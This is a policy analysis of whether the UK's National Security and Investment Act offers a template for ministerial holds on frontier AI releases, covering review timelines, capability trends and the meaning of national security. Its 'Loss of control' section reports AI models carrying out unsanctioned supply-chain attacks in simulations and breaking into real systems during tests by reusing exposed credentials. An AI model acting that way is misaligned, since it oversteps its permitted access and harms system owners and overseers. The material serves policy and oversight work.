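Ministers called in 54 of those 1,220 deals, or 4.4%. They also called in six deals that nobody had notified, which officials found by monitoring the market, according to the law firm Bristows. (Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) gives a higher call-in rate of 4.9%, because it divides all 60 call-ins by the number of notified deals.)

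| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Share of those called in | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| All call-ins, including deals nobody notified | 56 | 60 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Deals blocked | 1 | 1 |
| Average time to accept a notification | 7 working days | 11 working days |

Most in-depth reviews seem to end in clearance. In 2025–26, ministers called in 60 deals and made nine final orders, and the parties abandoned four deals. That leaves 47 that ministers had cleared or were still considering. The count is rough because an order made in April may follow a call-in from the previous winter.

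Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests that the fall in final orders may mean the government is becoming more selective. That may be right, but the numbers are so small that a few more or fewer difficult deals would be enough to explain the change. The share of deals called in has hardly changed since 2023, so the number of in-depth reviews has grown roughly in line with notifications.

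AI deals make up a modest part of this work. Defence accounted for 58% of the notifications reviewed, followed by military and dual-use goods with 23% and critical suppliers to government with 20%. AI's share was therefore no more than 20%. The same three sectors led the call-ins, where the second and third had 33% each, so AI had at most a third. The sectors with the most final orders were advanced materials with five, data infrastructure with three, and military and dual-use goods with two. That leaves AI with two at most, and possibly none. (One deal can belong to several sectors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

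The record of reviews under the Act mostly shows how quickly officials can assess buyers of defence companies. For many of those deals, they can check who owns the buyer and what it has done before, whereas someone reviewing a new AI model has to find out what the model can do.

### The stage without a deadline

The Cabinet Office reports that the government completed the first screen of every notified deal, deciding whether to clear it or call it in, within the statutory 30 working days, even though it received 16% more notifications than the year before.

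Buyers were still waiting longer, because officials were taking longer to accept notifications before the 30 days began. Goodwin gives the average time to acceptance as four working days in 2022–23, seven in 2024–25 and 11 in 2025–26, more than double the government's target of five. Acceptance is also the one early stage for which the Act sets no fixed limit. This probably contributed to the delay, since a team with too much work will put off whatever has no deadline.

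If officials took 11 working days to accept a buyer's notification and the full 30 to review it, the buyer would have waited 41 working days, or just over eight weeks. A developer planning a launch would care more about that total than about whether officials had met their statutory deadline.

Current figures are also hard to get. In April 2026 a peer asked for the average and longest acceptance times over the previous three months and the previous year. In the answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Investment in UK* (2026), the minister referred to the annual report for 2024–25, whose figures were already more than a year old. A buyer can usually allow for this uncertainty by building extra time into the contract, but it would be more of a problem for a developer trying to launch before a rival.

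Paul, Weiss says deals that go to a full examination usually take 3.5 to 4 months from filing to resolution. The firm also gives this as about 110 working days, which is closer to five months, so the figure is approximate. The Act's limit is 105 working days, not counting pauses or agreed extensions. The firm adds that the government is making more use of information requests, which can pause the review period.

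### Deals that never reach the government

The statistics include the four deals that the parties abandoned after a call-in, but not those dropped before notification. If a Chinese investor gives up on buying a British AI laboratory because its lawyers advise that ministers would probably refuse, the deal is never counted. Goodwin gives this deterrent effect as one explanation for the low number of interventions. Its other explanation, which would produce the same figures, is that the Act makes too many harmless deals wait.

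Statistics on a hold would have the same problem. If ministers cleared 95% of models, the law might cover mostly harmless ones, or developers might have stopped bringing the dangerous ones to Britain. Officials could learn a little more by asking developers which models they had launched elsewhere and why they had left Britain out, but they could not ask about models that developers had quietly decided not to finish.

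### How far AI moves during a review

One way to judge these delays is to compare them with how fast AI is improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with "time horizons". A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds at about half of the tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person ten hours. The model may finish those tasks in minutes, and it will fail at some that would take a person much less time.

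METR found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 15.7 weeks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, the Act's periods convert to doublings as follows.

| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in the best time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen (30 working days) | 6 weeks | 0.4 | 30% |
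| First screen plus average acceptance time | 8.2 weeks | 0.5 | 44% |
| First screen and full examination (105 working days) | 21 weeks | 1.3 | 150% |

If the best model had a horizon of ten hours when its developer notified the government, the best new model would have a horizon of about 13 hours by the end of the first screen and about 25 hours by the end of a full examination.

A model under review falls behind the newest models, but it does not become more dangerous, since nobody is changing it. If every model had to wait six weeks before its British release, British users would always be six weeks behind. On METR's trend, the best model they could use would have a time horizon about three-quarters as long as that of the best model available elsewhere. If every model went through a full examination, it would be about 40% as long. In either case the proportion would stay the same, so Britain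 would not fall further behind with each release.

The review may delay a release by less than the full six weeks, because the developer could use the time to test its safeguards or prepare its computers for new customers, which it might have needed to do anyway.

The 3.6-month doubling time is much more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change either way would put the full review at between 1.2 and 1.5 doublings. However, one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

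Doublings in AI time horizons may also not all be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, each doubling added a roughly constant amount of difficulty. Since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, this is less of a problem for the calculation now than it would have been in 2024.

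A more serious objection is that the tasks may not represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI inside their own companies. The extrapolated estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, British businesses would lose less from a six-week wait than the table implies.

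But ministers may still need to review safety quickly. A hold would mainly be about particular abilities, such as breaking into networks, and an average across ordinary office work may not show a sudden jump in one of those abilities.

### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind's releases in autumn 2026 illustrate the problem. In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported that Gemini 4 Neon was DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

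AISI was already evaluating an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 12 October. A 30-working-day review of Argon that began that morning would have ended on 20 November. By then Google DeepMind had given selected users a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and had released Neon on 18 November. If the law had covered all three, officials would have had three Gemini reviews open at once.

At that rate, a developer releases a model about every 12 days. If each review took six weeks, three or four of its models would be under review on a typical day. If every model went to a full examination, 12 would be under review. The developer would submit about 30 models a year, and five developers releasing at the same rate would submit about 150.

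This sounds manageable compared with the 1,220 deals that officials reviewed in 2025–26, but it would be much harder if each model needed specialist testing. Seven weeks is a short period for projecting a whole year, and Google DeepMind may have been releasing work it had saved up. Some of those models might also have fallen below the threshold for notification. Not all of the cheaper versions that developers often launch alongside their best models would need a review.

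### Amodei's waiting period

The most prominent proposal for a fixed delay comes from a developer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei opposes a pause in AI development but sets out five principles for legislation, including a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could extend substantially.

This wait of 60 to 90 days, or about 43 to 64 working days, looks similar to the Act's timetable. It would be longer than the first screen and would end around working day 60, the Act's first decision point after call-in. But according to the passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models during the wait, though it could still sell the model to the public. Under a hold, the developer could use the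 model to develop its successor but could not release it to customers.

Amodei separately argues that the government should be able to block a model's release, or its use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable, and that it should follow "a well-defined administrative process" in doing so. This proposal is closer to the Act, though Amodei does not mention the Act or say how many days the decision should take.

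Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using any new advanced model to help build the next ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The newspaper says the wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days because AI companies are under pressure to keep up with their rivals. Fourteen days include only ten working days, and officials take longer than that on average to accept a notification under the Act.

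Anthropic has accepted longer delays too. It put off pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. So at least one leading developer can withstand a delay the length of the Act's first screen. But Anthropic chose when to delay, and waiting six weeks to start training may cost a developer less than waiting six weeks to sell a finished model.

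A hold would probably do little to slow AI development overall. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two estimates are not independent, because both rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A hold on release would not even take the new model away from researchers. Its purpose would have to be to give officials time to test the model and everyone else time to prepare for it.

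### Time to test

The review of an AI release has to be long enough for AISI to do its work. At present, AISI's time with a model depends on when the developer provides it and wants to launch. If the developer gives access late or brings the launch forward, AISI can do less. A right to thirty working days with the model would change this, particularly if the developer had to supply the finished model with its safeguards on the first day.

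Some tests are quick, like the hacking test that two OpenAI models beat in five hours. Others depend on people trying one approach after another, and nobody can predict how long it will take to find a way around a model's safeguards. Six weeks without a successful attempt would be more reassuring than one week, but it would not show what a million users might find in the first month.

Officials would also need time to act on the results. If AISI found a serious weakness in the fifth week, the developer might fix it in the sixth, and the fix would then need testing. Because the Act has no short extension of the first screen, the minister would be under pressure to call in the model at that point. A hold could allow an extension of perhaps ten working days to test a fix that the developer had already made.

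### A quick screen for most models

The Act's record gives some support to screening most models quickly and examining very few at length. Officials can meet a 30-day deadline for more than a thousand cases a year, and ministers call in only a small share of them. The Act does not require officials to use all 30 days, so they could clear an ordinary update in an afternoon.

The 4.4% call-in rate would not apply to AI models, though. It is low partly because the duty to notify covers 17 broad sectors and many harmless deals, whereas a hold would cover only a short list of models that Parliament had picked out as possibly dangerous. It might be sensible for ministers to examine half of them in depth. With 20 notifications a year, that would mean ten long examinations, far fewer than the 60 call-ins of 2025–26. But developers of these models would then routinely risk a wait of several months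 before launching in Britain.

### Repeated updates

Developers also change models after release. If every change needed a new notification, officials would spend most of their time on trivial changes, and a developer might have to wait six weeks to release a fix to its own safeguards. Exempting small changes would let a developer split one large improvement into several small ones and never notify.

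The Act partly addresses this through its share thresholds, which apply to a buyer's total stake, however small each purchase is. A law on releases could similarly require each new version to be compared with the last one the government cleared.

Suppose the government clears a model that scores 40% on a test of hacking ability, and the law requires a new notification once a version scores at least ten points higher than the cleared model. The developer then makes three updates that each add four points. Each update is a small change from the version before, but the third brings the score to 52%, so the developer has to notify before releasing it. This would work only if the developer ran the test on every update and reported the scores honestly. The test would also have to cover the right abilities, because an update could leave the hacking score unchanged and make the model much better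 at designing pathogens.

Urgent safety repairs would need their own rule, because a flaw that users are already exploiting should be fixed without waiting for officials to check a notification. The simplest rule would let a developer release a repair immediately and tell the authority the same day. Developers would be tempted to describe other improvements as repairs, so the authority would need to be able to reverse an update, which is possible only for a hosted model.

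After a three-month examination, a developer may well have a better model and no wish to release the old one. It could withdraw the first notification and submit the new model, which would go to the back of the queue. Officials could examine the new model faster if the law let them reuse their earlier findings, since successive models often share training data and safeguards. They would still have to test whatever had changed. They should also have to accept or reject the new notification within a few days.

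## Does national security cover the harms a hold would address?

A hold needs a legal test for which models ministers may stop, as well as deadlines. The Act's test is a risk to national security, a term it does not define. Leaving the term undefined may work for takeovers, where the rest of the Act limits what ministers can do. Most of those limits depend on there being a buyer, so they would not apply to AI releases.

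### Why Parliament left it undefined

In December 2020 the Labour MP Chi Onwurah proposed nine factors that ministers could consider when judging a risk, from defence capabilities and supply chains to human rights and climate. She argued that the list would show businesses what ministers cared about without limiting ministers' discretion (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 1*, 2020). American law already had a similar list.

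Peter Grant, an SNP MP, wanted safeguards because earlier governments had treated striking miners and some trade union members as threats to national security. He also thought the list would help ministers in court. If a minister blocked a hostile buyer from taking over a software company to shut down British transport, the minister should not, in his view, have to prove that a transport shutdown is a security matter.

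Conservative MPs replied that judges might treat even an open-ended list as a guide to what Parliament meant, which could stop ministers acting on an unlisted threat. Nadhim Zahawi, the minister, feared that a list would have side effects on other laws that use the same phrase. He also promised that ministers would not use the powers for economic or political reasons. The committee rejected the list by nine votes to five. According to Linklaters' *UK's National Security and Investment Bill proceeds unscathed*, this left the Bill very different from the American and Australian systems, which set out detailed factors.

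Peers were also unhappy that the Bill did not define national security. In his second reading speech, *National Security and Investment Bill*, Lord Holmes asked for a broad definition that would still exclude yoghurt and bottled-water companies, which can count as critical assets in some countries. In March 2021 Lord Fox and Lord Clement-Jones proposed that the Act's objective should be to safeguard national security "in respect of economic and social harm". Baroness Noakes pointed out that this left out physical harm (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2021). But she was also uneasy about having no definition, because that would give the courts "a blank sheet of paper".

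Baroness Hayter suggested adding "public order and public safety" to the Bill, as Japan's law covers both. The minister, Lord Callanan, refused, saying the Bill was about national security, "nothing more, nothing less". He accepted that a danger to public safety could sometimes also threaten national security, and said ministers could then act. "National security" was left undefined mainly because threats change. This is a fair point, since a list of threats written in 2021 might well have left out software that can break into a company's network by itself.

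Lord Lansley made a different argument, which matters more for AI. He thought the Bill hardly needed to define "national security" because its other rules already limited ministers to cases where somebody gained enough control over certain kinds of company or asset. An AI release involves no buyer or change of control, so under a law on releases the limits on ministers would depend much more on what "national security" means. The case for defining the term is therefore stronger for AI releases than it was for takeovers.

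### The three risk factors

The government's statement under section 3 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* sets out three factors that ministers consider before calling in a deal, but it does not define national security either.

Target risk concerns what the company or asset does, or what someone could use it for. In one of the statement's examples, a British investor buys 49% of a start-up whose AI might have military uses. The investor has no known hostile ties, although its fund structure makes it hard to tell who ultimately owns it. The minister may still call in the deal because the technology is so sensitive.

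Acquirer risk is the risk posed by the buyer. Suppose a company with ties to a hostile country wants access to the source code for software that British air traffic controllers rely on. The buyer might want the code for ordinary business reasons, but the country's laws can force companies to share information with its security services, which could search the code for weaknesses.

Control risk concerns how much power the buyer gains. If a telecoms company with many British holdings buys another public network, the country could become too dependent on one owner. The minister may call in that deal even if the buyer seems trustworthy.

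Officials weigh the factors together. For example, an investor that raises its voting share in a financial services company from 15% to 26% gains control under the Act, but the minister is unlikely to call in the deal if neither the company nor the investor causes concern.

### What would replace the buyer

Officials reviewing a takeover ask what a particular owner might do with a company or asset, but before an AI release they would have to ask what anyone might do with the model, or what it might do by itself.

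Target risk is almost unaffected by this change, because officials can test what a model can do. Under the statement, ministers must already investigate some targets whoever the buyer is, because those targets are so sensitive.

Acquirer risk does not carry over to AI releases, because there is no single acquirer to investigate. Officials would instead have to estimate who would get access to the model, and how many of those people want to do serious harm but lack the skill. If a model had 100 million users and one in ten million wanted to build a weapon, officials could estimate that there were ten such users without being able to name them. They would also have to consider what the release would add to the risk, because holding back a model does little good if criminals can already download an equally capable one.

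For a release, officials would have to judge control risk by how much control the developer gives up, rather than by how much a buyer gains, as in a takeover. They would look at whether the developer could monitor users and withdraw the model, and at who could use it first. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. Days later, the company gave vetted security teams a version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer restrictions on cyber work. A model may be safe enough for a few hundred vetted teams but too dangerous for the public, so a law based only on a model's abilities would hold back too much or too little.

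The Act has no factor for a model that causes harm nobody asked for. The closest case in the statement is a careless buyer, such as a British company with poor information security, which can create a risk unintentionally. A law on releases would need a separate factor for how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

The statement gives a rough standard for judging particular harms, even without a definition of national security. It refers to damage to critical national infrastructure, government and defence assets, and Britain's military, intelligence, security or technological capabilities. It also covers helping hostile actors build such capabilities.

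### Help with cyber attacks

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest cyber test so far. Security specialists had reviewed the design, and AISI had not planted any way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

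GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a test network on its own in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary subscriber could use the public version to break into a real company. It better indicates what would happen if a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, since users could then remove the safeguards.

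AI-powered cyberattacks easily fit the national security standard. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the test by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its chief had already warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)).

It is less clear how many attacks a hold would prevent. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. Holding the next frontier model would not stop such attacks. A hold would be more useful against a model that could find new flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI treats a model as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously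 unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. Parliament could write a similar threshold into law.

Defenders could use the extra time a hold would give them. In September an NCSC official argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June.

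### Help with biological weapons

A model that helped someone make a contagious pathogen could threaten the whole population, and any sensible reading of "national security" covers that risk. Metreweli, the head of MI6, said in December that the service was working to identify risks from the development of chemical and biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026).

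The boundary is harder to draw for smaller attacks. A model that explains how to poison one person is normally a matter for the police, but ministers could call it a matter of national security if the model explains how to poison a city's water supply. Many dangerous substances fall between these cases, and the minister would have to judge how many people an attacker could realistically harm. Callanan's answer in 2021 suggests that a threat to public safety can qualify once it is serious enough.

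Evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is also harder to get than evidence that it can hack. AISI can have a model attack a simulated network, but it cannot have a volunteer build a biological weapon to test the model's advice. Officials would have to rely more on expert judgement, and they could not publish the most worrying findings.

### Loss of control

An AI system that escapes human control could threaten national security even if nobody intends harm. If it shut down the electricity grid, the damage to the country would be much the same as if a foreign state had done it. A developer might still argue that a misbehaving model is a product safety problem, since the statement is mostly about people with hostile intentions. But Metreweli treats loss of control as a security matter, and in The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) calls for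 urgent mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities from surging beyond human control.

Officials have some evidence to work with. The AI Security Institute found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts. Martin reports that some models got into real systems while undergoing security tests that summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The models came from four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

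A hold on release could stop a developer from giving millions of people a model that had behaved this way in tests, though it would not have prevented the test incidents themselves. To avoid arguments in court, Parliament should state that a model can endanger national security even if nobody intends harm.

### Mass persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

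In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised about 7p more per person than a neutral conversation did, and AI raised about 21p more.

AI seemed to win by producing more factual claims than a person could type. Its advantage over the best human group disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. Accuracy mattered little because participants could barely tell true claims from false ones.

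Among participants who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to spend 14 minutes talking to a chatbot.

Whether a persuasive model threatens national security depends mostly on who uses it. A foreign intelligence service that used it to disrupt a British election would be a threat. Callanan told peers that ministers could call in a deal that threatened democracy seriously enough to endanger national security. But a British party could use the same model to win votes, and a charity could use it to raise money. A takeover review can distinguish between these users by looking at the buyer, whereas a hold would stop all of them from using the model.

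A minister who held back a model because it was good at political argument would also be deciding what help the opposition could get before an election. Grant's example of the miners is a good reason not to allow this. A model's persuasive ability should therefore count as a national security risk only when officials have specific evidence of hostile foreign use. Even then, blocking the foreign users' accounts would usually be better than delaying the release for everyone, although blocking accounts would not be possible for a model released with open weights.

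### Harm to children

A companion chatbot that encourages lonely teenagers to hurt themselves could do terrible harm, and there is a strong case for stopping the company from offering it to children. But that harm does not threaten infrastructure, defence or the state. It is hard to argue that Parliament meant "national security" to cover it, because the minister refused in the Lords debate to add even public safety.

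A hold on frontier models would be a poor remedy in any case. The harm depends heavily on how a company designs the chatbot and who can use it, and an old or small model could do the same damage. Rules on age checks, product design and harmful content would also apply to chatbots built on old or small models.

### The case for a security test

A national security test would keep the power narrow. Ministers could hold a model that helped attackers disable a hospital's computers, but they would need another law to deal with one that gave bad financial advice.

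The term "national security" is undefined, so it doesn't narrow the test by itself. Zahawi promised to keep economic and political reasons out of decisions, but a later minister might disagree, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess ministers on security. The test would be narrow only if Parliament added more precise rules.

A security test would also justify keeping some evidence secret. Nobody should publish the exact questions that led a model to explain how to make a pathogen, and a developer should not learn which terrorist group the security services are watching. But this justifies withholding only such details, not the whole case for a hold.

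The third argument is that ministers and intelligence chiefs already talk about AI as a national security matter. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, described it as central to national security in a speech reported by the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Metreweli's December speech covered cyber disruption and the use of AI to "accelerate conflict and drive mistrust", according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026). A bill that used the same language might be easier to pass. But in the same speech Kendall called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, so politicians who agree that AI is a security matter can still oppose holding back a model.

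### The case against it

A security test leaves out most of the harms that worried the human rights committee, such as discrimination and sexualised deepfakes. Supporters can correctly reply that a narrow power to hold frontier models need not legally replace other laws, but a government that had just passed a security law might tell campaigners that it had dealt with AI and had no time for another bill.

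Secrecy could also lead to bad decisions. Whether a model can break into a well-defended network is partly a scientific question, and outside researchers may notice mistakes that officials have missed. Readers can allow for the setup error in the Zero Energy test because they know about it. If the test had been secret and a minister had delayed a model because of it, people outside government might never have learned of the error.

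AISI has shown that officials can publish a good deal. It released a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), along with its summary, while both models were among the most capable in the world. A law on holds could require ministers to publish the test method, the main results and any known flaws, and to withhold only what would help an attacker or expose an intelligence source. This would work better for cyber attacks than for biological weapons, where even the method may reveal too much.

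The most serious objection is that ministers may stretch national security to cover economic policy. The government's account of Kendall's speech treats control over AI as fundamental to "economic security, energy security and defence security", and moves from there to backing more British AI companies. Onwurah argued in 2020 that economic and national security were inseparable. The section 3 statement already mentions dependencies that could lead to a national security risk. On that basis, a minister might argue that Britain depends too much on foreign AI and hold an American model for six weeks while a British rival prepares its own launch.

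Zahawi's promise would be weak protection against this, because a promise made in a committee does not bind later ministers. Parliament could instead limit holds to listed harms, such as serious cyber attacks, weapons capable of mass casualties and loss of human control, and forbid ministers to consider the commercial interests of British developers. To answer the objection from 2020 that any list will go out of date, Parliament could let ministers add new harms by regulations, as the Act already does for sensitive sectors.

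## Should a minister decide, and can the courts check the decision?

Even if Parliament listed the harms carefully, someone would have to decide whether a particular model was dangerous enough to hold. Under the Act a minister decides, and a company that objects to a final order can ask the High Court to review it. Two companies have done so, and both lost, although in the second case the judges found that the minister had broken the Act's rule on giving reasons.

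### How a case reaches the minister

The High Court's judgment in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), the first of those cases, contains the fullest public account of the process. Officials can take the early steps on the minister's behalf. In that case, a deputy director of the Investment Security Unit sent the call-in notice, and the Unit's director made the interim order. But the minister decides personally whether to make a final order.

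The Unit prepares three documents for that decision: a risk assessment, a comparison of possible remedies and a summary of the parties' arguments. The comparison covers how well each remedy would work, whether the parties would comply, how easily the government could enforce it and what it would cost. The Foreign Office adds a diplomatic assessment, and the department responsible for the sector adds an economic one. The minister receives all this with a recommendation and a note of any disagreements among officials. Other ministers can send their own views.

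The Unit has little technical knowledge of its own and relies on other public bodies for it. In the first case, which concerned a broadband company, the NCSC explained how a network's owner could use it for spying or sabotage. For an AI release, AISI would presumably provide the technical explanation.

Because the Act refers only to "the Secretary of State", the decision can move between departments. The Business Secretary held the power in 2022, and Cabinet Office ministers took over in 2023. As late as March 2026, Darren Jones spoke on behalf of the Cabinet Office when he made the government's statement on the Act's regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security and Investment Bill 2019-21 Alert Sample*. The Unit moved in July, and the decision now appears to belong to Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary.

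### What other people find out

The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the government has to announce only its final orders. Officials can therefore examine a deal for months and clear it without the public ever hearing about it. A hold on an AI model would be harder to keep secret, since British users would soon notice that Americans had a model they did not. A law on holds might as well require the authority to announce each one.

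The parties learn more, but often late. The call-in notice in the broadband case mostly repeated the wording of the Act. The company waited five months for a letter explaining that the government was worried about its owners. It saw the Unit's three assessments only after it had gone to court, and then only in summary.

Parliament mostly scrutinises decisions after they are made. In the broadband case, the minister wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee on the day of the order. MPs also get an annual report, but Dechert notes that the latest one, covering the year from April 2025, came out in July 2026. A call-in at the start of that year therefore took about 15 months to appear in the published figures. It can also be hard to tell who made a decision, because the annual report for 2023–24 on the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* uses "the Government" to mean the minister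 and, in a few places, the officials who exercise the minister's powers.

None of this lets MPs test the secret part of a decision. But members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, and a law on holds could require ministers to send the committee the full reasons for each hold.

### Going to court

A company can challenge a final order only by judicial review. The court asks whether the minister applied the right legal test, followed a fair procedure, gathered enough information and reached a conclusion that a reasonable minister could reach. In an appeal on the merits, by contrast, a court or tribunal hears the evidence and makes the decision again. If AISI and a developer disagreed about whether a model's safeguards worked, a tribunal hearing such an appeal could decide the developer was right. A judge in a judicial review would normally ask only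 whether the minister had good enough grounds for believing AISI.

Covington's *Five Takeaways from the First Court Challenge* (2025) describes this as a challenge to "the process and not on the merits", which is nearly right. However, when an order interferes with a company's property, the company can also rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judge must then decide for themselves whether the order is proportionate. This makes little difference in practice because judges give great weight to the minister's view of national security.

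Under section 49, the company must file its claim within 28 days unless there are exceptional circumstances. Ordinary judicial review usually allows up to three months. Both companies filed on the 28th day.

The government can also ask the court to consider evidence that the company may not see. If the court agrees, the judge hears that evidence in private, without the company or its lawyers. Security-cleared barristers called special advocates see the evidence and argue for the company's interests. The judge then writes a public judgment and a secret one. The company may therefore lose partly because of evidence it had no chance to answer.

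### The broadband company

LetterOne, an investment group with Russian founders, bought a dormant British company for £100 in January 2021 and turned it into Upp, which built broadband networks in East Anglia. When LetterOne told officials about its plans, a senior official said she could not imagine ministers calling in the purchase. A minister then wrote that the government "warmly welcomes LetterOne's continued confidence in the UK".

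Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Britain imposed sanctions on four of LetterOne's five founders. The government called in LetterOne's purchase of Upp that May. LetterOne accepted that its ownership of Upp created a national security risk, but argued that ministers could manage the risk without forcing a sale. Officials drew up conditions that would have restricted LetterOne's access to Upp's sites and data, given the government a veto over board appointments and required outside audits twice a year.

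Two senior NCSC experts reviewed the package and concluded that it would not meaningfully reduce the risk. Officials also worried that sanctions might end while the network was still in use, and the Act would not let ministers call in the same purchase twice. The Foreign Secretary wrote in support of the NCSC's view, and the Home Secretary and the Culture Secretary supported a sale. Officials finished their advice on 19 December 2022, and the Business Secretary read it and ordered LetterOne to sell the whole company the same day.

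LetterOne argued that the order was disproportionate and unreasonable, that the minister had ignored other legal powers that could have dealt with the risk, and that the process was unfair. It also wanted compensation. It said the court was just as well placed to decide, because the Unit had admitted having no expertise in how an owner might exploit a broadband network.

In November 2024, Mrs Justice Farbey rejected all of LetterOne's arguments. She held that officials did not need to be experts themselves if they could draw on experts elsewhere in government. Parliament had given the assessment of security risks to ministers, whom voters can remove, so "the scope for the intervention of unelected judges is limited". On fairness, she accepted that the government could have told LetterOne more, but held that a process that could have been better was not necessarily unfair.

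LetterOne appealed only on compensation. By then it had sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 for less than the £143.7 million it had invested, and it argued that buyers had offered less because they knew it had to sell. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in November 2025 (*L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*). The judges assessed proportionality for themselves and decided that it was enough for LetterOne to keep the proceeds of selling on the open market to any buyer who posed no security risk. If an owner can be made to sell a whole company on those terms, a developer whose launch was delayed by a few months would probably struggle to claim its lost revenue.

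### The chip designer

The other case concerned FTDI, the chip designer whose Chinese owners had to sell their 80.2% stake. According to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*, it was only the second challenge to a decision under the regime.

The High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) shows how little FTDI's owners knew about the case against them. In May 2024 officials told them that the risk was the transfer of British chip technology to China. In August officials added a second risk, that the owners could use FTDI to disrupt critical national infrastructure that relied on its products. Officials had referred FTDI to a web page listing 13 broad sectors, and it asked which infrastructure they meant. It had found none that depended on its chips, which mostly connect devices by USB, and it said that it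 could not manipulate the chips after sale.

Officials advised Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister then responsible, that a final order to deal with the technology transfer would be "neither necessary nor proportionate". They recommended a sale solely because of the new risk to infrastructure, and the Treasury dissented. But the order McFadden signed in November 2024 listed both risks, without indicating that only one justified it.

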